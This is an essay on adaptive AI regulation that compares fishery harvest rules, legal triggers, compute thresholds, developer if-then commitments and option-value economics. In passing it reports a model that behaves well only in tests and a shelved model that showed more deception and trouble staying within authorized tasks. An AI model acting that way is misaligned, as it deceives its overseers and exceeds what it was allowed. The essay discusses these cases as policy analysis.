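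For a harm that could happen only once, regulators have no comparable series of trials, and the first failure would be the catastrophe itself. Even if a regulator counts each year without a catastrophe as a clean trial, ten clean years rule out only a yearly chance above about 26 percent. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean years, and the models would change many times in that period.

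Engineers who build nuclear plants and aircraft get around this partly by testing each layer of protection separately. Suppose three safeguards would all have to fail before a catastrophe. With 300 trials of each and no failures, a developer could put each one's failure rate below about 1 in 100. If the safeguards failed independently, the chance of all three failing together would be below about 1 in a million, so 900 trials would establish what would otherwise take about 3 million trials of the whole system. But the safeguards may not be independent, because a single flaw, such as a model that behaves well only in tests, could defeat all three at once.

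Near misses, in which one safeguard fails but another holds, are among the few real-world sources of evidence on whether safeguards fail together. LawAI wants developers to report them in Europe and California. Under SB 53 as it stands, a developer could leave many near misses unreported because nobody was hurt.

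## Triggers that turn evidence into action

Officials do not always act on accurate data. Canada's government set a high cod quota for 1989 after its scientists had corrected most of their error, and officials at Glen Canyon Dam withheld cool water this year even though the evidence for releasing it had improved. In both cases, acting was sure to have a cost that season, its benefit was uncertain and years away, and officials could always wait for one more survey. If officials wait three years while a fish stock shrinks by 15 percent a year, the stock loses almost 40 percent of its fish.

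A trigger is a measurable condition, set in advance, that requires a stated action when it is met. Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, call triggers "pre-negotiated commitments" and compare them to traffic lights. A red light marks a legal limit that the agency may not cross. A yellow light means a protected resource is being harmed and the agency must do more to protect it, and a green light allows development. The parties negotiate the triggers before the data arrive, when they do not yet know who will lose from the results.

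### A fishing rule with a built-in response

Fisheries managers often use a harvest control rule, a formula that converts the latest estimate of a stock into a catch limit. Benson, Cooper and Carruthers (2016), in *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries*, describe the "40–10" rule, which the Pacific Fishery Management Council has accepted. If the stock is above 40 percent of its unfished size, the fleet may fish at the full rate, the one that gives the largest sustainable catch. Below 10 percent, it may not fish at all. In between, the rate follows a straight line:

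rate = full rate × (S − 10) / 30

Here S is the stock as a percentage of its unfished size. At 25 percent, the rate is 15/30 of the full rate, or half. The table applies the rule to an invented stock with an unfished size of 100,000 tonnes and a full rate of 20 percent a year.

| Stock (tonnes) | Share of the full rate | Allowed catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 100% | 8,000 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 2,500 |
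| 15,000 | 17% | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0 |

The catch falls faster than the rate because the fleet takes a smaller share of a smaller stock. The slope also reduces the effect of measurement errors. If the survey is off by one percentage point, the rate changes by about 3 percent of its full value. If the rule instead switched from full fishing to none at 25 percent, the same error could open or close the whole fishery, and the fleet would have a strong incentive to dispute the survey.

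### Testing a rule before using it

Scientists can test a harvest rule on a computer before managers adopt it, which they call management strategy evaluation. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014), in *Management strategy evaluation*, describe the steps, which come down to these:

1. Managers express their objectives as numbers, such as the average catch, its variation from year to year, and the effect on the stock.
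2. Scientists list what they are unsure about and build several simulated fisheries that cover the plausible answers.
3. In each simulated fishery, the computer generates survey data with realistic errors, applies a candidate rule to the data, and removes the resulting catch, allowing for imperfect enforcement.
4. The remaining fish breed and produce the next year's data, and the cycle repeats for decades.
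5. Managers compare how the candidate rules performed and choose one.

The scientists look for a rule that does acceptably well in every simulated fishery, so they do not have to agree on which one is closest to the truth. The method therefore suits deep uncertainty in which experts hold conflicting models.

Benson and colleagues used it to compare the 40–10 rule with the standard American plans for overfished stocks, which aim to rebuild a stock within ten years if that is possible. They simulated six types of fish, each starting at 6 to 12 percent of its unfished size, with 300 runs of 90 years for each combination of fish and rule. Depending on the type of fish, the 40–10 rule rebuilt the stock at least as fast as the standard plan in 78 to 98 percent of the runs, although many of these were ties. It did well because it closed the fishery when the stock was small. Catches were lower than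 under the standard plan in the first ten years but similar over forty.

A simulation covers only the possibilities its builders thought of. Rochet and Rice (2009), in *Simulation-based management strategy evaluation*, ask in their subtitle whether the method is "ignorance disguised as mathematics". Punt and colleagues concede that a poorly conducted evaluation is likely to be less useful than a conventional stock assessment followed by ad hoc advice. They recommend that every rule come with scheduled reviews and an "exceptional circumstances" clause specifying when managers may override the rule.

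### How tested rules have performed

Southern bluefin tuna is the best-known success. The stock had fallen to about 5 percent of its historical size by 2010, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025). In 2012 the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) began using a simulation-tested rule to set catches. Its 2026 assessment put the stock at 28 percent of the unfished level, up from 23 percent in 2023. The target is an even chance of exceeding 30 percent by 2035, and CCSBT now expects to meet it by 2028. The commission had already cut catches before 2012, so the rule probably explains only part of the recovery.

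This year the commission's scientists declared exceptional circumstances because the 2025 catch rate was so high. They judged the risk to the stock to be low and kept the rule's limit of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029. That is 3,000 tonnes above the current limit, the largest increase the rule allows. The cod fishery showed that a high catch rate does not always mean a healthy stock, but the cap on increases limits the damage if the scientists are wrong.

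Indian Ocean skipjack tuna has had a harvest rule since 2016, but the rule has not controlled the catch. Merino (2025), in *Consideration of Exceptional Circumstances for the skipjack tuna Management Procedure*, found that catches had exceeded the limit by an average of 26.2 percent since 2018. The 2024 catch was a record 764,521 tonnes, against a limit of 628,606. ICSF, an organization that supports fishing communities, points out that the rule set a total for the whole ocean without dividing it among countries, which is a likely reason for the excess because no country had its own limit. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission gave itself until 2026 to develop a way of holding catches to the limit. The limit for 2027 to 2029 is 565,745 tonnes, so countries would have to catch 26 percent less than in 2024. Merino sees no sign in the abundance data that the stock is declining, so the excess may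 have done no harm so far.

A rule can also become ineffective if managers need exceptions too often. According to *How to Efficiently Craft a Management Procedure*, managers agreed on a rule for Greenland halibut in about a year, but exceptional circumstances arose in most years and they had to revise it in 2017. The same guide reports that the rule for Atlantic bluefin tuna took eight years, partly because decision-makers could not agree on what they wanted until the end. An AI rule that took eight years would be out of date when it took effect.

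### The delta smelt

American courts have dealt with a more basic failure, in which a trigger has no action attached. The delta smelt is a threatened fish found only in California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, where two large water projects divert river water. In 2005 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the projects could pump more water without jeopardizing the species. It accepted that pumping would hurt the smelt but relied partly on an adaptive plan to avoid or reduce the harm.

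The plan listed conditions for each month, such as the water temperature and how close the smelt were to the pumps. If a reading crossed its limit, a working group decided whether to meet and, if it met, whether to recommend a change, such as less pumping. A management team then decided whether to follow the recommendation. The fall 2004 survey had produced the lowest smelt index on record, but the Service left that result out of its analysis.

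Conservation and fishing groups sued over the plan. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), Judge Oliver Wanger of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California called it "in substance an organizational flow chart" because it required meetings but no protection for the fish. He held that protective measures must be specific, reasonably certain to happen and enforceable. California's water department objected that fixed responses would destroy the plan's flexibility when nobody could estimate the smelt population. Wanger agreed that managers need flexibility, but contrasted the plan with one near Sacramento that required developers to pay a conservation fee and let managers adjust the fee as they learned more. In 2002, an Arizona court had rejected a similar promise by the Army, which had listed ways to save water at a base without committing to any of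 them.

The Service issued a new plan in 2008. One measure, described in the *Consolidated Delta Smelt Cases* opinion, limits how strongly the pumps may draw river water backward. It can start when the Delta's water reaches 12°C and ends on June 30, or earlier if the water near the pumps reaches 25°C. Officials can set the limit anywhere from 1,250 to 5,000 cubic feet per second, but they can no longer choose not to protect the fish. Because the numbers were specific, water users could challenge them. Wanger found the Service's justification for them inadequate in 2010, but an appeals court upheld the plan in 2014.

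Schultz and Nie examined six plans for federal lands and wildlife and found that courts and citizens often had little power to enforce the plans' triggers. They prefer to call these plans contingency planning, because an agency can respond to a bad reading without learning what caused it. Triggers therefore complement the competing models of adaptive management but do not replace them. Schultz and Nie consider where to set a trigger the hardest question. *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012) adds that people also dispute the baseline, as they did when Canada lowered its threshold for a critically depleted cod stock. Even so, Schultz and Nie think agencies can design enforceable triggers that help them learn.

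### Signposts and lead times

Harvest rules suit decisions that come up every year, but for decisions that come up once in a generation, such as replacing a flood barrier, planners use adaptive policy pathways. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues, describes the method. Planners map the possible sequences of actions and estimate the conditions under which each action would stop being good enough. They then choose signposts, which are measurements to watch, and set a trigger value for each. When a signpost reaches its trigger value, work on the next action must begin.

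A trigger has to leave enough time to carry out the action. Suppose a barrier can cope with 60 centimeters of sea-level rise and a new one takes 25 years to build. If the sea rises 1 centimeter a year, construction must start when the rise reaches 35 centimeters. At 1.5 centimeters a year, it must start at 22.5 centimeters.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a model becomes worth stealing for a hostile government once it scores 60 on a test of dangerous skills, and its developer needs nine months to build security good enough to prevent the theft. If scores rise by two points a month, the developer must start when the model scores 42. If they rise by four points a month, it must start at 24. Because experts disagree about the pace of AI progress, a trigger should be set for a faster pace than the one they consider most likely.

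### Compute thresholds

To do better than the smelt plan, an AI trigger needs a condition that is measurable, set in advance, binding, and hard for the regulated company to rewrite.

Compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, do well on all four. Developers can estimate this number before training begins. In the EU, a developer whose model passes the 10²⁵ threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and then evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The company can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission has the power to amend the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A state department will recommend updates each year, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

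Even when companies cannot change a threshold, the next government may be able to revoke it easily. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### If-then commitments

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written triggers for themselves in the form of if-then commitments, which name a dangerous capability and the safeguard it requires. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must make sure that users cannot easily get that help. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* considers these commitments promising but insufficient, because they do not cover every developer, carry no penalties, and leave private companies to decide how much safety is enough.

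Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace. A pause by one company indeed does little if its rivals continue, but that was just as true in 2023. A commitment that the company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome gives outsiders little assurance. In November, the organizers of a statement against Anthropic cited the change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

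A company can also act on its own tests at considerable cost. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites reports of more deception and of trouble staying within authorized tasks. This is the best evidence so far that a developer's own standards can stop a release. However, OpenAI set the standards, ran the tests and made the decision, and nobody outside the company could have required it to shelve the model. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

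### Proposals for binding triggers

Skladany proposes that legislators pass contingent laws now, which would take effect only if certain things happen. If jobs disappeared, supplemental unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich would begin automatically. If jobs grew, workers would get better sick leave. Some provisions would use a sliding scale, like the slope in the 40–10 rule, so that taxes rise with inequality. The employment triggers are clever because a government can measure total employment without working out how many jobs AI destroyed. The triggers for AI models are vaguer. Skladany suggests banning certain training data once models reach a "predetermined AI benchmark" but does not specify one.

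Skladany also argues that such laws would give companies stability by letting them know in advance which rules their actions would trigger. According to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *MLMA Master Plan 9. Adaptive Management*, clear triggers in fishery plans should likewise make management more predictable.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for the leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators time to test it first. But a developer could avoid the wait by releasing several models that are each only slightly stronger, unless the law measured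 the total gain since the last wait. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable because large developers can afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals, but the wait would mainly affect the leading companies.

Amodei's plan appears to go further than the bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Judicial review would protect companies from officials who act on a hunch or for political reasons. But if evaluators thought a model had a 5 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe within two years, most people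 would want the government to step in, and its lawyers would struggle to call the risk imminent. In the smelt case, the agency had to show that its protections were reasonably certain before the projects could rely on them. Under the bill, the government would have to prove the danger, largely with evidence from the company.

| Trigger | Measurable | Set in advance | Binding | Hard for companies to rewrite |
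|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If-then commitments | Partly, with tests the company chooses | Yes | No | No |
| Skladany's contingent laws | Yes for jobs, not yet for models | Yes | If enacted | Yes, except by lobbying |
| Amodei's plan | The wait is, but "much stronger" needs a definition | Partly | If enacted | Depends on who writes the definition |
| Bill Anthropic circulated | No, a judge would weigh each case | Only the legal standard | If enacted, once a court rules | Yes, but companies hold most of the evidence |

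### When the trigger measures the wrong thing

The EU threshold passes all four tests but may still miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones, because it is based on training compute, which is only loosely related to danger. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ operations today would need only an eighth of that in three years and would fall well below the threshold. Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, but a model can pass them and still be dangerous in use.

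Regulators can limit the harm from inaccurate triggers by attaching milder actions to them. Suppose 100 models cross a compute threshold and 5 of them are dangerous. A ban would block 95 harmless models. Requiring an outside review of each model, at $1 million per review, would cost $20 million per dangerous model found, assuming the reviews catch all 5. The results could then trigger stricter measures. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach. Models that cross its compute threshold face testing and reporting duties, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold for the same duties.

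Using more than one indicator also helps. If two independent indicators each catch 70 percent of dangerous models, together they will catch 91 percent. False alarms also increase. If each indicator wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models, together they will flag 19 percent. As with layered safeguards, the gain is smaller if one flaw can defeat both.

A mediocre trigger that requires a review is usually better than letting officials judge each case, provided that regulators can correct the trigger quickly. Discretion lets officials choose the right measure for each case, but it also lets them do nothing, as they could under the smelt plan.

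No trigger exists for a danger that nobody has imagined, so AI rules also need an exceptional circumstances clause. Regulators should be able to use it to tighten a requirement at once, but should have to publish their evidence and get an independent review before loosening one. In tuna management, the commission's scientists decide whether circumstances are exceptional, whereas under if-then commitments the developers decide for themselves.

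## Reversibility and the value of keeping options open

A trigger is useful only if the action it requires still works when the trigger is met. A developer that finds its chatbot helps people build weapons can switch the chatbot off, but if it has already published the model's weights, other people will have copies that they can run themselves. Regulators therefore need to know how much of something they could undo before they allow it.

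### What waiting is worth

The economics of irreversible decisions dates from 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, studied investments such as building on wild land. A builder who leaves a valley alone this year can still build there next year, but cannot restore the valley after building. If people will soon know more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, called option value, because it keeps the choice open until then.

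Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new technology. If the technology is safe, it earns 10 in each of two periods. If it is unsafe, it causes a total loss of 50, whenever adoption starts. There is a 20 percent chance that it is unsafe, and research during the first period will establish whether it is.

- Adopting now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the government will adopt the technology in the second period only if it is safe.

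Waiting gives up a period of earnings but avoids the chance of losing 50. Without the research, a government that waited would face the same odds with only one period of earnings left. Adopting then would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the government would never adopt, and waiting would be worth 0.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing the option value with the advantage of waiting over adopting now. The option value is the difference between the value of waiting with the research and waiting without it, which is 8 − 0 = 8 here and can never be negative. The advantage of waiting over adopting now is 8 − 6 = 2, and it can be negative. If the chance of harm were 5 percent, adopting now would be worth 16.5 and waiting 9.5. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of harm is above one in six. Irreversibility is a drawback to weigh against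 the benefits of adopting, which are sometimes large enough to justify going ahead.

Companies face the same problem when they can postpone building a factory. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the value of postponing in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment is mathematically the same as option value. Postponing is valuable only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

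Now suppose the government can end adoption after one period at a cost of 10, including any harm done by then. Adopting now is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14, more than waiting. The government's best alternative is worth 8, so it should be willing to pay up to 6 to make the technology reversible.

### When only use teaches

If people can discover the harm only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth 0, while adopting now is still worth 6. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and think it is less common than it seems. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting down the forest. AI involves both kinds of learning. Evaluators can test whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent before anyone uses it, but they cannot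 find out how five years with an AI tutor affects a child until children have used one for that long.

Even then, full adoption may not be necessary. If trying the technology in a tenth of the economy is enough to reveal any harm, the trial is worth 0.8 × (1 + 10) − 0.2 × 5 = 7.8, which is almost as good as free research. A smaller trial is better, as long as it reveals as much. The one-site salmon pilot that Walters and Hilborn opposed would not have met that condition.

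### The argument for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the logic of waiting to a technology, such as generative AI, that every sector of the economy can use. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The best plan is to start with the sectors where the technology could do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows.

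Their numerical example assumes a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not then stop using it, and the yearly damage in each would be one to five times its output. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster would lower its probability from 20 percent to about 8 percent, and 40 years would lower it to about 3 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

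In the model, people should adopt a better technology more slowly because damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities. The model discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at a yearly rate g has a present value of 1 / (0.04 − g). The old technology grows at 2 percent, so g is 2.6 percent in the first case and 3.8 percent in the second, and the present value rises from about 71 to 500. A short delay also gives up little, because most of the benefits lie in the distant future.

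This makes the result quite sensitive to the discount rate. At 6 percent, the two present values would be about 29 and 45, a much weaker contrast. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the faster technology would then reach full adoption first, after about 24 years compared with 31 for the slower one. They also find that faster growth justifies quicker adoption where the damage would be smaller than the output. They advise caution in interpreting their conclusions, and the figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than a timetable. The model also has a single planner, so it leaves out rival countries that might adopt faster.

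Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the harm, and that the most dangerous sectors may adopt it first. Their example is AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption in every sector without changing the order. They suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to adopt it. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised testing.

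Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that in this model people learn about the harm as time passes, even if nobody uses AI. Gans instead assumes that the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of the economy that uses the technology. Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 a period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 50 a period. A regulator who expects to learn nothing should refuse AI if the chance of harm is above 20 percent. If use reveals the harm and the regulator can then withdraw AI, the regulator should accept a chance of up to about 33 percent, because harmful AI would be used for one period instead of two. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best pace of adoption in Gans's model. Optimists would adopt AI on current evidence, and pessimists would not.

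| How people discover harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| By research | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The appropriate model depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory tests miss how people adapt. For example, AI may demotivate students at first but later give them new ways to learn. Limited use is often the only way to learn about such harms. Regulators cannot learn about catastrophes this way, so Acemoglu and Lensman's caution makes more sense there, provided that someone is doing the research.

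### Deciding without agreed probabilities

All of these calculations start from a probability, but under deep uncertainty the parties have no probability that they agree on. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, replaces the single forecast with many possible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it in four steps:

1. The people involved list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
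2. Analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, each describing a plausible future.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which each plan fails.
4. The participants weigh the trade-offs and repair the plans, and then repeat the process until they settle on one.

Analysts often score plans by regret, the difference between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. Suppose a government can permit an AI product, ban it, or release it in stages and withdraw it if problems appear. The harm could be mild or severe.

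| Option | Payoff if harm is mild | Payoff if harm is severe | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | −200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Staged release | 70 | −30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Staged release has by far the smallest maximum regret, though it is not the best option in either future. Lempert and colleagues also suggest asking what someone would have to believe to prefer another option. Here, permitting the product is best on average only if the chance of severe harm is below 15 percent, and banning it is best only if the chance is above 70 percent. Two officials who put the chance at 20 and 60 percent could both support staged release without settling their disagreement.

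That advantage depends on being able to withdraw the product. If the government could not, and severe harm therefore meant a loss of 150, staged release would have a largest regret of 150, and the ban would have the smallest, at 100. Staged release would not be the best choice on average at any probability of severe harm either. A government that phases in a product without the power to withdraw it loses some of the benefits and still faces most of the danger.

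The method has helped with real decisions. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures, and in nearly 120 of them it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. The high costs came mainly from futures that combined at least 10 percent less rain, less water seeping into the aquifers, and larger climate effects on imported water than expected. RAND then kept the plan's first steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap exceeded a threshold. This reduced the number of high-cost futures to about 30. The agency chose a similar plan with more water recycling and storage, which reduced the number to 25. These results are simulated, but they suggest that most of the improvement came from the ability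 to change course.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine robust satisficing, the decision rule that usually accompanies the method. The rule favors the option that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures. They see its appeal, because a policy that is best on someone's best guess may be disastrous on other estimates that fit the evidence equally well. But to say that an option does well in more futures, analysts have to count the futures, and counting each one equally in effect treats them all as equally likely, which the method was supposed to avoid. The water agency's figure of 120 out of 200 would have been higher if RAND had included more dry futures. Mogensen and Thorstad think analysts may be able to answer this problem when they compare sets of probability estimates, but that it is harder to escape when they compare the futures themselves.

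Mogensen and Thorstad also object to regret as a standard because it depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the government cannot withdraw the product and the ban wins. Now add a reckless fourth option, a subsidized crash release that yields 180 if harm is mild and −300 if it is severe. Its largest regret is 300, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best payoff under mild harm to 180, so the ban's largest regret rises to 180 and the irreversible staged release wins with 150. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding extreme proposals. They prefer a fixed standard, such as never losing more than 50, especially for catastrophes, because the end of human civilization would be a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it.

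They reach no firm conclusion about the rule and note that the method is too new to have a track record on long-term decisions. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that these methods contribute most at an earlier stage, when people decide which actions and futures to consider. This was their main contribution in the water case, where the agency learned which combination of conditions to worry about.

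### Which AI decisions governments can undo

Officials often say that a cautious step keeps their options open, but this is true only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, summarizes earlier research on what makes a choice a genuine option. The decision maker needs a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a real decision to make when the time comes. AI decisions meet these conditions to very different degrees:

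| Decision | Who could undo it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a model on the developer's own servers | The developer, almost at once | Harm already done and any output users have saved |
| Publishing a model's weights | Nobody | Every copy that people have downloaded |
| Letting schools and companies come to depend on AI | The users, over years and at rising cost | Lost skills and abandoned alternatives |
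| Passing a law or creating an agency | The legislature, if it can find a majority | Money spent on compliance, and interests that favor the rule |

The developer of a hosted model can block an abusive user, quickly repair a safeguard for everyone or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies on other people's computers, and those people can train the model further to remove its safeguards. The developer also loses this control over any copies made from stolen weights. Winter and Bullock point out that a developer can delay a dangerous model only while its weights are secure, because a foreign government that already has them does not need to wait for the release.

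Publishing weights also has large benefits, since researchers can study the model directly and small companies can build on it without depending on a few developers. Option value does not decide whether these benefits outweigh the danger, but it favors offering hosted access first and publishing the weights later, because published weights cannot be recalled. The delay will be informative only if the developer also tests a copy without safeguards, since an absence of incidents on its own servers partly reflects protections that others will be able to remove. The case for waiting is weaker if someone else has published an equally capable model, because waiting then does little to limit access to those capabilities.

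Economic dependence is harder to govern because nobody decides on it at a single moment. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. A technology can also crowd out safer versions of itself. Gans cites research showing that early choices about nuclear reactors followed military needs and made it harder to switch to designs that might have been safer. He proposes funding research on neglected kinds of AI, so that a regulator who discovers a harm has an alternative to switch to.

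### When caution becomes permanent

Regulation can also be hard to reverse. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, for instance when companies buy equipment that serves only one purpose. Rules also last because repealing them takes political effort. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock, so a federal mistake could last a long time.

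In the earlier example, waiting was worth 8 because the government would allow the technology as soon as research showed it to be safe. If there is a 25 percent chance that the ban would stay in place anyway, waiting is worth only 0.75 × 8 = 6, the same as adopting now. If the chance is higher, the government should adopt now even though adoption is irreversible. An expiry date would strengthen the case for a temporary ban by lowering that chance.

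Winter and Bullock's main example of lasting harm from regulation is nuclear power. They argue that excessive rules made it too expensive and probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from the pollution of other fuels. A rule can also stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have taken a new law. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its leading reasoning system.

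A legislature can repeal a bad law, although slowly, but no authority can recall published model weights. Delaying AI can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment it could have found. Regulators therefore have to compare how large each loss could be and how long it would last.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy for avoiding both kinds of lock-in, which they call radical optionality. Governments would mostly avoid restrictive rules for now and build the ability to regulate well later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

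- Within ten years, AI may cause a transition as large as the industrial revolution.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- Because the technology has military uses, governments will eventually have to oversee it.
- Building the capacity to do so takes years.

They reject leaving everything to the market because of the third assumption. Even people who think governments overregulated nuclear power do not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. They also reject detailed rules written in advance, because governments have been bad at predicting technology. In a podcast interview, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), they add that Europe's precautionary approach risks producing rules that regulators lack the expertise to enforce.

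Their proposals are more specific than the name suggests:

- Developers would publish their general safety policies and report sensitive details, such as test results, to a federal office. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Independent auditors would later check that companies follow their own policies.
- Federal law would protect any employee who reports a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. California's SB 53 specifically protects only certain employees who work on catastrophic risks.
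- Congress would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and give it a broader mandate in law. Governments would also subsidize independent evaluators.
- Governments would hire faster and pay more, and could keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as its American counterpart receives.
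- Washington would write voluntary security standards to protect model weights from theft, and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts.
- Agencies and allied governments would set up secure ways to share information before they need them.
- Regulators, who can act faster than legislatures, would define which models count as frontier models and keep the definition up to date.
- Congress would not block state AI laws until it had settled on a federal approach. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with nothing to replace them. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

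The strategy is radical because its spending is nearly unlimited. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome would justify a program many times over. Their argument supports a much larger budget than any government has now. But it would justify nearly every program equally, so it cannot help a minister choose between them, and skilled evaluators are scarcer than money.

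### Too little or too much

People who want stricter rules can object that radical optionality preserves the government's options but lets companies close off other people's. Nothing on the list would stop a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning gives an extra reason to delay an irreversible act, but Winter and Bullock would mostly delay the rules against it. They reply that restricting AI in democracies might not make the world safer, because authoritarian states would continue their research, and that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. The first point is a reasonable objection to stopping research, but it is weaker for publication, because a country whose companies are ahead can gain time by keeping their best weights private. The second relies on a historical record that mostly concerns technologies people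 could correct as they went along.

Others think preparation is no substitute for law. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that if Congress does not act on AI, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. Some campaigners would halt the development of the most advanced systems. Winter and Bullock say these campaigners should still support Winter and Bullock's own measures, which are more likely to pass and do not rule out stricter ones later. That may be too optimistic, since a legislature that has passed a popular transparency law may feel it has dealt with the problem.

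Britain's government has expertise in AI but little law to govern it. Its AI Security Institute is among the best in the world, but it usually depends on companies for access to their models. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in September that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centers to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Neither limit helps with models that American companies build and British people use. Winter and Bullock want mandatory reporting as well as expertise, so Britain has adopted only part of their strategy.

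The opposite objection is that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026), in a shorter article on the strategy, concedes that nobody can promise governments won't abuse such powers. The essay proposes limiting the danger by expanding staff and information instead of emergency powers. It cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. It also suggests that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

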